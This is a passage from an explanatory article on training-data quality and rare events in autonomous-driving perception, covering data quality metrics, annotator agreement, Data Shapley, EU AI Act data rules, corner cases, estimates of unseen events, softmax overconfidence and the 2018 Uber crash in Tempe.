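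| night | rainy | no |

This dataset scores a perfect 1, although it contains no pedestrian on a rainy night. A pair also counts as covered after a single image, and conditions that the engineers left off the list don't affect the score. Even so, the metric is much more useful than the number of images, and it identifies specific images to collect to improve variety.

### Sixteen measurements of a heart dataset

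Medical researchers have made one of the most thorough attempts to choose data quality metrics for a particular use. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) drew a list of data quality dimensions from a systematic literature review. The revised list has 26 dimensions in five groups: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency.

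For Metric Hub, Becker and colleagues collected 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions that are suited to numerical measurement. The other 12 depend mainly on qualitative assessment. Each metric has a card with its definition, range and common mistakes in using it. Each of the 14 dimensions has a decision tree, where users answer questions about their data and task to find suitable metrics.

Becker and colleagues tried this on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second heart recordings from 18,885 patients, which developers use to train models that recognise heart conditions. They used the decision trees to select 16 metrics.

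They could not measure accuracy in the usual sense because nobody had a second, more reliable recording of the same heartbeats. The decision tree led them instead to entropy, which measures how unpredictable a signal is and roughly indicates noise. Most of the recordings had only one annotator, so they had no usable metric for wrong labels, and the 16 numbers could not show whether the diagnoses were right.

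Interpreting other results required someone who knew the dataset. The patients' ages spanned 298 years because the dataset's makers had replaced the oldest patients' ages with 300 to protect their privacy. Only 37% of the metadata was present, but the metadata covered 26 varied columns, and Becker and colleagues did not think the low figure necessarily meant poor quality.

The metrics were better at detecting deliberate changes. The Hill number measures how evenly a dataset is divided among groups. For shares $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, one version is $1/\sum p_i^2$, which equals 2 for two groups of the same size. When Becker and colleagues drew a subset with 4,000 men and 1,000 women, the Hill number for sex fell from 2.00 to $1/(0.8^2+0.2^2)=1.47$. In a subset with far fewer healthy patients, a measure of imbalance between diagnoses, which equals 1 at perfect balance, rose from 3.59 to 8.77.

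Such changes can be difficult to interpret. A subset from a single recording device had higher entropy than the full dataset (0.13 against 0.10). The device may have been noisy, but the patients in the subset were also older on average and had a different mix of diagnoses, and either difference could have changed the signals.

Becker and colleagues also had no thresholds for deciding whether a value was acceptable. They could say that one subset was less balanced than another, but not whether 1.47 was good enough for a model that would diagnose women. They think most of the metrics are, for now, mainly useful for comparisons within one dataset.

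### How much annotators agree

When several people label the same examples, a team can measure how consistent they are. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 patches.

| | B: pedestrian | B: background |
|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian | 15 | 5 |
| A: background | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 patches, but some of this agreement would occur by chance, because both usually choose "background". Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

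$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator used each label as often as before but chose independently. Each uses "pedestrian" 20% of the time, so $p_e=0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.8=0.68$, and kappa is $0.22/0.32$, or about 0.69.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one class is rare, as pedestrians are in most road images. If A and B agree on one pedestrian and 89 background patches, and disagree on the other ten in the same way as before, they still agree 90% of the time. But $p_e$ rises to about 0.887, and kappa falls to 0.11. *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics* (Barrett and Sherman, 2019) mentions this as a known weakness of kappa. The low value is still informative for a safety engineer, because A and B agreed on only one of the 11 patches that either called a pedestrian.

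Barrett and Sherman used an alternative, Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with missing labels and more than two annotators. It equals $1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Their annotators rated how closely pairs of legal sentences matched in meaning. Two attorneys worked through five rounds of instructions before alpha reached 0.889. Five less experienced annotators then labelled 35,136 pairs, each only once to save money. Twice a week, several of them labelled the same small sample, and the attorneys explained any mistakes.

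In most of these samples alpha was above 0.8, a common benchmark for very good agreement, but the results varied a lot at first and didn't settle until about the 20th of 21 samples. A single check at the start would have made the annotators look more consistent than they were. Barrett and Sherman think the attorneys' feedback caused the improvement, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group without it.

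High agreement is still not evidence that the labels are correct. If all ten disputed patches in the first table show people half hidden by parked cars, each annotator has missed five of them. A supervisor who told both to label such patches "background" would raise kappa from 0.69 to 1, but would also double each annotator's errors from five to ten.

### What a single example is worth

A different approach is to measure how each training example affects a model. Data Shapley, a method from 2019, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the training examples, and the winnings are the model's score on a test set.

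Let $D$ be a training set with $n$ examples, and let $v(S)$ be the test score of a model trained on a subset $S$. The value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in score from adding example $i$ to the examples in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those examples come before $i$ in a random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in score from adding example $i$, taken over every possible order of adding the training examples one by one.

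Suppose there are three examples. A and B are almost identical pictures of a pedestrian with correct labels, and C has a wrong label.

| Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A alone, or B alone | 70% |
| C alone | 44% |
| A and B | 74% |
| A and C, or B and C | 64% |
| A, B and C | 71% |

Three examples can be added in six orders. C lowers the accuracy by 6 points in the four orders where it comes first or second, and by 3 points in the two where it comes last. Its value is the average, $(-24-6)/6=-5$ points. The same calculation gives 13 points each for A and B. The three values add up to 21 points, which equals the improvement in accuracy from 50% to 71%.

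A simpler method is to remove one example and retrain. Removing A from the full set lowers the score by only 7 points, because the model can still learn the same thing from B. A team relying on this test might decide that neither picture mattered much and delete both. Data Shapley avoids this mistake by also including what A contributes when B is absent.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data, and 100 examples have more than $10^{30}$ subsets. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to shuffle the examples, add them one at a time, record how the score changes, and repeat with new random orders. Examples added late to a large training set usually change the score very little, so once the changes become negligible, the program stops and counts the rest as zero. This still requires a lot of retraining, so Fast-DataShapley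 instead trains a neural network to estimate the values. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) applies the Shapley value to whole datasets rather than single examples.

The values still depend on the test set, however quickly they are calculated. If the test labels contain the same systematic error as C, adding C may raise the score and so give the wrong label a positive value. If the test set has no wheelchair users, a training image of one will get a value near zero, even if it is rare and useful.

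The values can also shift even when the test examples come from the right distribution. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) examines changes such as noise in the test set and the number of test examples near the boundary between two classes. It warns that the choice of test set could distort prices and audits based on these values. If a company paid data collectors by Shapley value, it could change their pay just by choosing another test set. Data Shapley can help a team with a trustworthy test set decide which examples to inspect or remove, but it can't replace a measure of data quality that works without such a test set.

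### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes data quality a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses and AI safety components in some regulated products. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and ..." for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of where and in what circumstances people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

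Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for any of this. Much of the article concerns how developers manage their data. They must consider where the data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, what it is supposed to represent, and which gaps prevent compliance.

Developers can record such information in a datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It lists answers to standard questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected it and which uses they advise against. A datasheet doesn't produce a score, but it can reveal that every image came from one city in summer, which a count of empty cells would not. It will still omit any gap that nobody noticed.

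The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act have been postponed to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI under those laws.

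European standards are supposed to provide detailed guidance. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes it in the EU's official journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

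The scope of prEN 18284, the draft European standard for datasets, includes metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*. Work began in September 2024. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters hoped to send the text to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

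The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets drafts skip the final vote after a successful enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. This saves time, but an unclear metric could remain in the published standard until somebody revises it.

An outline from June 2025, described by Davenport in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, has separate chapters on raw data and annotations, and another on the independence of test data. This suggests that the drafters have at least considered shared defects. For cars, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that safety standards for AI paid less attention to the role of data than general AI standards did.

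### Could one score serve every purpose?

Many researchers doubt that a universal score for data quality is possible, because quality depends on how the data is used. For example, daytime footage suits a delivery robot that works in daylight but not a car that drives at night. A score computed only from the data must be the same for both uses, so it will be wrong for one.

The argument is sound, but it still allows a score that takes both the data and the intended use as inputs. Cheng and colleagues' coverage metric works this way, since the engineers supply the list of conditions. Some aspects of quality also hardly depend on the intended use. An unreadable image file or a distance of minus 12 metres is a defect for almost any purpose, and a program can find both.

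Combining many metrics into a single number can also hide a serious flaw. Suppose a driving dataset scores 1 on accuracy, completeness, consistency and currentness, but 0 on coverage of night driving. The average is 0.8, even though a car trained on the data may hit people in the dark. Becker and colleagues suggest alternatives, including a traffic-light system with a minimum for each metric. This would stop high scores from hiding a very low one, but someone would first have to set the minimums.

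Setting them requires evidence about when poor data begin to cause failures, and little exists. Ullrich and colleagues considered it unclear how data quality specifically affects safety. The dimensions also interact, as the heart recordings from a single device illustrate, so researchers have to isolate one at a time. A team could train the same pedestrian detector several times with 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 night images, keep the rest of the data fixed, and count how many people each version misses after dark. This would give a defensible minimum for that detector and camera, but only for a condition the team already knew to vary.

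## How rare dangerous events go missing from training data

A team can't set a minimum number of examples for a situation that nobody has recorded or thought of. There are a great many kinds of dangerous situations and each is rare, so even a large fleet of recording cars misses many of them.

### What counts as a corner case

Engineers call such situations corner cases or edge cases, but they disagree about what the terms mean. An early definition by Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, required a relevant object, in a relevant location, that the driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image may be unpredictable, but it rarely matters to the driver because it is in the sky. A pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path doesn't count either. Bolte and colleagues measured predictability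 by comparing a network's prediction of the next video frame with the real frame. They limited relevant objects to eight classes that can move, such as people, cars and bicycles, so a tree lying across the road would not have counted.

Heidecker and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, sorted corner cases for cars with several types of sensor into layers. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) summarise the scheme in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*. The sensor layer covers faults such as dead pixels, and the content layer covers unfamiliar objects, places and scenes. The temporal layer covers events that unfold over several images, such as a pedestrian disappearing behind a turning car. A separate method layer covers the limits of the model, including failures caused by incomplete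 training data.

Lists of this kind depend on what people find unusual. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that one earlier scheme classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. They define a corner case by the training data instead. If $x$ is a sensor image, $y$ is its correct label and $P_D$ is the distribution of the training data, then a new example is a corner case when

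$$P_D(x,y)\approx 0.$$

A semantic corner case is a new object in an otherwise familiar scene, such as an aeroplane on the road when the training data contain only ordinary traffic. It usually affects only part of the image. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole sensor image changes, as when fog covers a street and every training image shows clear weather. Fog stops being a corner case once the training data include enough foggy images.

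The two definitions can give opposite answers:

| Situation | Bolte and colleagues | Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft in the sky, with none in the training data | No | Yes, semantic |
| Fog over a street where everyone moves predictably, with no fog in the training data | No | Yes, covariate |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a trailer, with many such scenes in the training data | Yes | No |

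The data-based definition is more useful for finding coverage gaps, but it doesn't account for danger or set a threshold for "approximately zero". Hardly any two camera images match pixel for pixel, so an engineer still has to decide which images are similar enough to count as the same situation. To judge whether missing data make a car unsafe, the engineer has to establish both that the situation is rare or absent in the training data and that the system is liable to handle it wrongly.

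A corner case is different from an outlier, which is any value far from the rest of the data. One dead pixel in a camera image is an outlier, but the other pixels are usually enough to recognise a pedestrian. A corner case can also lie between familiar examples. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), the self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman gives the example of a damp road after rain, when the training data contain only dry roads and wet ones.

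An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to fool a network. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows a photograph of a bus that an image classifier no longer recognised after tiny changes to its pixels. Some researchers count adversarial inputs as corner cases, but more miles of ordinary driving would not supply them, because somebody has to construct them.

Other events are dangerous but familiar. Overtaking a cyclist on a street with no cycle lane can lead to a collision, but a good driving dataset contains many examples of it. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) calls this a risky scenario. It also describes the reverse, a railway crossing that is new to the system but safe to cross because its gates are open.

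Ordinary things can be missing too. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it on rain or construction zones. A dataset can also lack combinations of familiar things. A car at a fixed stop sign should stop and then continue when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. A dataset could contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs without including a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole.

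Koopman says that any mistake by an autonomous vehicle means, by definition, that it has met an edge case, unless its equipment is defective. Under this definition, engineers could not test whether networks fail on corner cases, because every failure would count as proof of one. For a fair test, they have to establish which situations are rare in the training data before they see how the network performs.

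### How many kinds of event remain unseen

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous event, and a car meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. Together they occur once per 100,000 miles. If the events are independent and their rates stay constant, the probability that a particular kind has not occurred after $m$ miles is $e^{-m/100{,}000{,}000}$. The expected number of unseen kinds is therefore

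$$1{,}000\times e^{-m/100{,}000{,}000}.$$

After 20 million miles this is $1{,}000\times e^{-0.2}$, or about 819.

| Miles recorded | Events recorded | Kinds still unseen | Average miles until the next new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 million | 200 | 819 | 122,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 368 | 272,000 |
| 200 million | 2,000 | 135 | 739,000 |
| 500 million | 5,000 | 7 | 14.8 million |

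After 100 million miles, the fleet has recorded 1,000 events, as many as there are kinds. Because some kinds have occurred several times, more than a third have not occurred at all. In the next 100 million miles, the fleet records another 1,000 events, but only about 233 are of a new kind. Even then, about 271 kinds have occurred just once, and one example may not be enough to train on.

This calculation is optimistic because it makes every kind equally common. Real events may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a large share of the total risk comes from a huge number of very rare kinds. Koopman compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles:

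| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per occurrence of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises recorded in 1 billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average occurrences of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after engineers fix every kind they saw | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are 100,000 kinds of rare dangerous situations, a billion miles of driving and about a thousand successful fixes make the car only 1% safer. Each fix addresses one kind of situation, which the car would probably not have met again for 100 billion miles.

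A mixture of common and very rare kinds of event may be more realistic, and it can mislead a development team. Suppose half the risk in the 1,000-kind example comes from 500 kinds that each occur once per 100 million miles, and the other half from 500,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 billion miles. The total is still one event per 100,000 miles. After 500 million miles, the fleet has seen almost all the more common kinds but only 0.5% of the rarer ones. If the engineers have fixed everything they saw, the event rate has halved to about one per 200,000 miles, but another 500 million miles will barely reduce it further.

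In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that a heavy tail of rare events could stop a company from reaching acceptable safety if it only drives its cars and fixes failures as they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the same problem for the process in ISO 21448, where engineers keep adding newly found hazards to a catalogue. Finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than any company could afford.

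The rates in these examples are invented, and Koopman's 2018 slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, say that the shape of the distribution isn't essential and that the real difficulty comes from the rarity of dangerous situations in a world with so many variables. Koopman's comparison partly supports them, because all the kinds of event in each case are equally common, so neither case has a tail in the strict sense. The seriousness of a coverage gap depends on how much of the total risk comes from kinds of event too rare for the fleet to record. The shape of the distribution affects that share, but shapes other than a long tail can also make it large.

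### Estimating what the data lack

A team can't count the kinds of event it has never seen, but how often recorded events repeat can indicate whether many remain. In Koopman's comparison, two fleets each record 1,000 surprises. If one fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, it has seen almost every kind several times. If the other faces 100,000 kinds, about 990 of its 1,000 surprises are of a kind it has seen only once, which suggests that many more kinds remain unseen.

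The Good–Turing estimate turns this observation into a number. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), it came from work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing during the Second World War, when they were trying to break the Enigma cipher. If a team has recorded $n$ events, and $f_1$ kinds occur exactly once among them, then

$$\text{probability that the next event is of an unseen kind}\approx\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

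This is because, if the team compares each of the $n$ recorded events with all the others, an event is of a new kind only if that kind occurred once. The share of such events is $f_1/n$, and the next event on the road should be new about as often.

In the 1,000-kind example, a fleet that has driven 20 million miles would be expected to record 200 events, with about 164 kinds occurring exactly once. The estimate is $164/200=0.82$, which agrees with the 819 kinds out of 1,000 that remain unseen. After 200 million miles, the estimate is about $271/2{,}000=0.135$, again close to the true share. The team can calculate it from its own records without knowing how many kinds exist.

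The estimate gives the total probability of all unseen kinds of event, but doesn't identify them or measure how dangerous they may be. It also assumes that the recorded events come from the same conditions as future ones. If severe crashes destroy the recorder, as the product owner told Gopinath and colleagues, those crashes will be missing from both $f_1$ and $n$, and the estimate will be too low if they tend to be of unusual kinds. A fleet that never drives in snow can't use its records to estimate the probability of unseen kinds of event in snow.

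The result also depends on how engineers divide events into kinds. If they put every "pedestrian steps into road" event in one category, it will contain many repeats, but if they separate the events by clothing, weather, street and time of day, nearly every kind will occur only once. Neither choice is automatically right. A category is too broad when the network can handle some of the situations in it but not others, and the engineers may not know this until the network fails.

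### What no events in many miles can prove

Suppose a car drives $n$ miles without a particular kind of event. If the event has probability $p$ per mile, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, or approximately $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. The car's developers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three.

After 20 million miles without a particular event, the upper limit on its rate is one event per 6.7 million miles. In the example with 1,000 kinds of event, the true rate is one per 100 million miles, so the limit is about 15 times the true rate. The team would need about 300 million miles without the event to bring the limit down to the true rate.

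In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years to collect.

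The estimate in years assumes the example's small fleet, and a larger one would need less time. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the calculation dated and lists further limits. Each software update or change on the roads could make earlier miles less relevant, and the human death rate varies so much with circumstances that it is hard to choose one figure for comparison.

RAND's figure also concerns the total death rate, not the coverage of the training data. In the 1,000-kind example, a fleet that had driven 275 million miles would still not have encountered about 64 kinds of dangerous event. It could pass the statistical test with none of them in its training data.

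### Recorded events that a network may not learn

Even after a fleet records a rare event, a network may have trouble learning from it, because the useful information is in the rare examples and ordinary examples make up almost all the data. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. The problem gets worse as cars drive more safely, because they then provide fewer dangerous events for further training.

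Training averages the pushes that different examples give to each parameter. Let $Y$ be the push from one randomly chosen example on one parameter, let $p$ be the share of rare examples, and let $I_B$ equal 1 for a rare example and 0 for an ordinary one. Liu and Feng assume that the pushes from ordinary examples average to zero, so that the whole average push, $\mu$, comes from the rare ones. They also assume that the squared size of a push doesn't depend on whether the example is rare, so $E[Y^2I_B]=pE[Y^2]$. Then

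$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{Var}(YI_B)&=pE[Y^2]-\mu^2\\&\le p\,(E[Y^2]-\mu^2)=p\operatorname{Var}(Y).\end{aligned}$$

The variance with all the data is therefore at least $1/p$ times what it would be if the ordinary examples contributed nothing. If one example in a million is rare, the variance is at least a million times as large.

Suppose one example in 1,000 is rare and pushes a parameter by +1, while ordinary examples push it by +1 or −1 at random. The average push is 0.001. In a batch of $n$ examples, the average varies by chance by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the batch needs a million examples to bring that variation down to 0.001. If the training procedure could filter out the ordinary pushes, a batch of 1,000 would be enough, even though it would contain only about one rare example.

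Liu and Feng write that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, but this depends on their definition of rarity as $-\log_{10}p$. A one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6, and the ratio of the variances is $10^6$, which is just $1/p$. In the simple illustration, the signal shrinks as the event becomes rarer, but the noise doesn't grow. Their earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), describes this more clearly as a low signal-to-noise ratio. It also explains that the rare examples should include near misses as well as crashes, because a system needs to learn which actions prevent a crash.

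The two assumptions are difficult to satisfy together in an ordinary pedestrian detector. At the start of training, all pushes may be of similar size, but those from ordinary examples don't average to zero because the network still has to learn what roads and pedestrians look like. Later, the pushes from ordinary examples may average close to zero, but each one is also small. If the detector gives "background" a probability of 0.99 for a correctly labelled background patch, the push on the background score is 0.01. For a rare pedestrian it misses, the push on the "pedestrian" score might be 0.9, so the rare example stands out more than it would under the theorem's assumptions.

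Liu and Feng acknowledge that they make their assumptions mainly to keep the theory simple, and say the variance can still rise dramatically when the pushes from ordinary examples only roughly cancel. The experiments they cite used software that learns to control surrounding traffic in tests of autonomous vehicles, not a pedestrian detector. The calculation is good evidence that rare examples can have too little influence on training, but it doesn't predict how often a detector will fail to learn them.

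They also argue that common methods for unbalanced data can handle a ratio of about 1,000 to 1, while the ratio in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to 1. They cite Kalra and Paddock for the larger figure, but that report counts crashes, injuries and deaths per mile driven rather than examples in a training set, so the comparison is loose. A team could make its dataset much less unbalanced by discarding most of its uneventful miles.

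A large network could also memorise a rare example it sees many times without learning to recognise a similar event on another street. Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised random labels in a similar way.

### Why ordinary quality checks miss the gap

Most quality checks examine only the records that exist, so a dataset can pass them all and still contain no example of a person holding a portable stop sign.

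Rare diseases can go missing from medical data in the same way. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 50,000, and a hospital collects 20,000 chest scans to train a diagnostic model. The chance that the collection contains no case of the disease is $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67%. If it contains none, having more radiologists check the labels would not find one.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to situations that have some examples but too few. Its measure is the total probability of situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. The paper applies this measure to a public sample of 275 hospital admissions, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. About 95% of the probability fell in diagnoses with fewer than five examples.

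Pal and colleagues did not train a model on these admissions, so that figure doesn't mean a medical model would fail on 95% of patients. It reflects the tiny sample and the detailed diagnosis codes as much as medicine itself. The researchers also estimated each diagnosis's probability by its share of the 275 admissions, which gives a disease with no cases a probability of zero. The result therefore covers diagnoses with too few examples but leaves out those with none, which the original Good–Turing estimate is meant to capture.

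The measure does help to explain why a good average can hide a gap. If $B$ is the share of real situations with too few examples, then

$$\text{overall accuracy}=(1-B)\times\text{accuracy elsewhere}+B\times\text{accuracy in the gap}.$$

Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time in situations well covered by its training data, and always wrong in the 0.1% of situations with too little data. A test set drawn from the same recordings may contain none of those situations, in which case the detector would score 99%. Even if the test set included every situation in its true proportion, the score would only fall to 98.9%.

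Engineers often compare new recordings with the training data to see whether the distribution has shifted, but this check can also miss the problem. Pal and colleagues point out that it may correctly find no shift, because the rare events were always part of the distribution and the original sample was too small to include them.

For the same reason, a dataset can be a fair sample of driving and still have dangerous gaps. The fleet in the 1,000-kind example recorded its 20 million miles without favouring any road, season or time of day, yet 819 kinds of event are still missing. To cover them, the team would have to make rare events much more common in its training data than they are in real driving.

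## What a perception network does with something it has never seen

When a car encounters a kind of object missing from its network's training data, the outcome depends on the network and on all the software between the network and the brakes. Later software may correct for the network's mistake, but the car can also crash even if its sensors detected the object in time.

### From the camera to the brakes

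A conventional driving system passes information through four stages. A detector draws a box around each part of a camera image or laser scan that may contain an object. A closed-set classifier assigns each box to one of a fixed list of classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. Many networks do both jobs at once. A tracker links the boxes over time to estimate each object's speed and direction. A planner predicts where the objects will go and chooses the car's path and speed.

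Suppose someone rides an electric scooter into the road, and the developers collected their data before such scooters existed. The classifier has no class for the rider but must still choose from its list. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, expect that it would generally choose "pedestrian". This mistake is fairly harmless if the planner uses the tracker's measured speed. But a planner that assumes a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second will expect the rider to cover 2.8 metres in two seconds, while a scooter travelling at 6 metres per second will cover 12.

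The harm from a forced choice therefore depends on which wrong class the network picks and what the planner does with it. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network confuses it with another sign that means stop, the car still stops. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) distinguishes an error, which is a wrong output from the network, from a failure, which is a malfunction of the whole driving system. It stresses that many errors never become failures.

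The network can also report nothing. During training, a detector classifies many regions of each image, and those without a labelled object count as "background". Street scenes often contain crates, bins and loose tyres that nobody labelled because they were not on the class list. Classifying them as background lowers the loss, so training pushes the network towards ignoring such objects. If a crate later falls off a lorry, the detector may draw no box around it. Even a box with the wrong label would give the planner something to avoid. Without one, the tracker has nothing to track, and the planner treats the lane as clear unless another sensor picks up the crate.

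An object that appears in no training image at all could meet with either response, depending on which familiar things it resembles.

### Why a high probability is no warning

Ideally, a classifier would give every class a low probability when it met something unfamiliar. Willers and colleagues write that a car with reliable information of this kind could give more weight to its other sensors, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand control to the driver. But softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, cannot give every class a low probability.

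The network first computes a score for each class, known as a logit. Softmax converts the logits $z_1,\ldots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so with three classes they can't all be below a third. They also depend only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do logits of −8, −9 and −10. If very low logits meant that a patch barely resembled any known class, the probabilities would not show it.

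Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence can even grow as inputs get further from the training data. Their result covers ReLU networks, a very common type whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one every logit is a straight-line function of the input.

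Multiplying all the values of any input by a growing number $\alpha$ moves the input outwards along a ray. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening, so the probability of its class approaches 100%.

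For example, suppose that two classes have the logits $1+2\alpha$ and $3+\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Logit of class 1 | Logit of class 2 | Probability of class 1 | Probability of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 21 | 13 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Between the last two rows, the evidence for class 1 has not increased. Only the gap between the two logits has grown, because each logit changes linearly with $\alpha$. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have logits with exactly the same slopes in a region. Engineers often make a network less confident by dividing all its logits by a constant, called the temperature, but the network still becomes overconfident at a larger $\alpha$. With a temperature of 4, class 1 reaches 99.97% at $\alpha=34$ instead of $\alpha=10$.

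The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a ray leaves the set of possible images, perhaps long before it reaches its final region. They therefore also multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. For ordinary networks trained on four different datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. However, a working car camera is unlikely to record anything like these images.

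Their tests with real photographs are more relevant to a car. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on new images of those classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 76% on CIFAR-100, which has other classes. Confidence therefore carries some information, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the images of the familiar classes would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers and about 72% of the CIFAR-100 images.

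Hein and colleagues then penalised the network during training for confident predictions on noise. It now accepted only 12% of the house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on its normal task, but it still accepted 71% of the CIFAR-100 images. Noise seems to be a poor substitute for unfamiliar objects in otherwise ordinary photographs, the kind of input a car is most likely to encounter.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

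On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had done. The car was under computer control at about 45 miles per hour, and its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
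|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

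"Other" was the class for unknown objects. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

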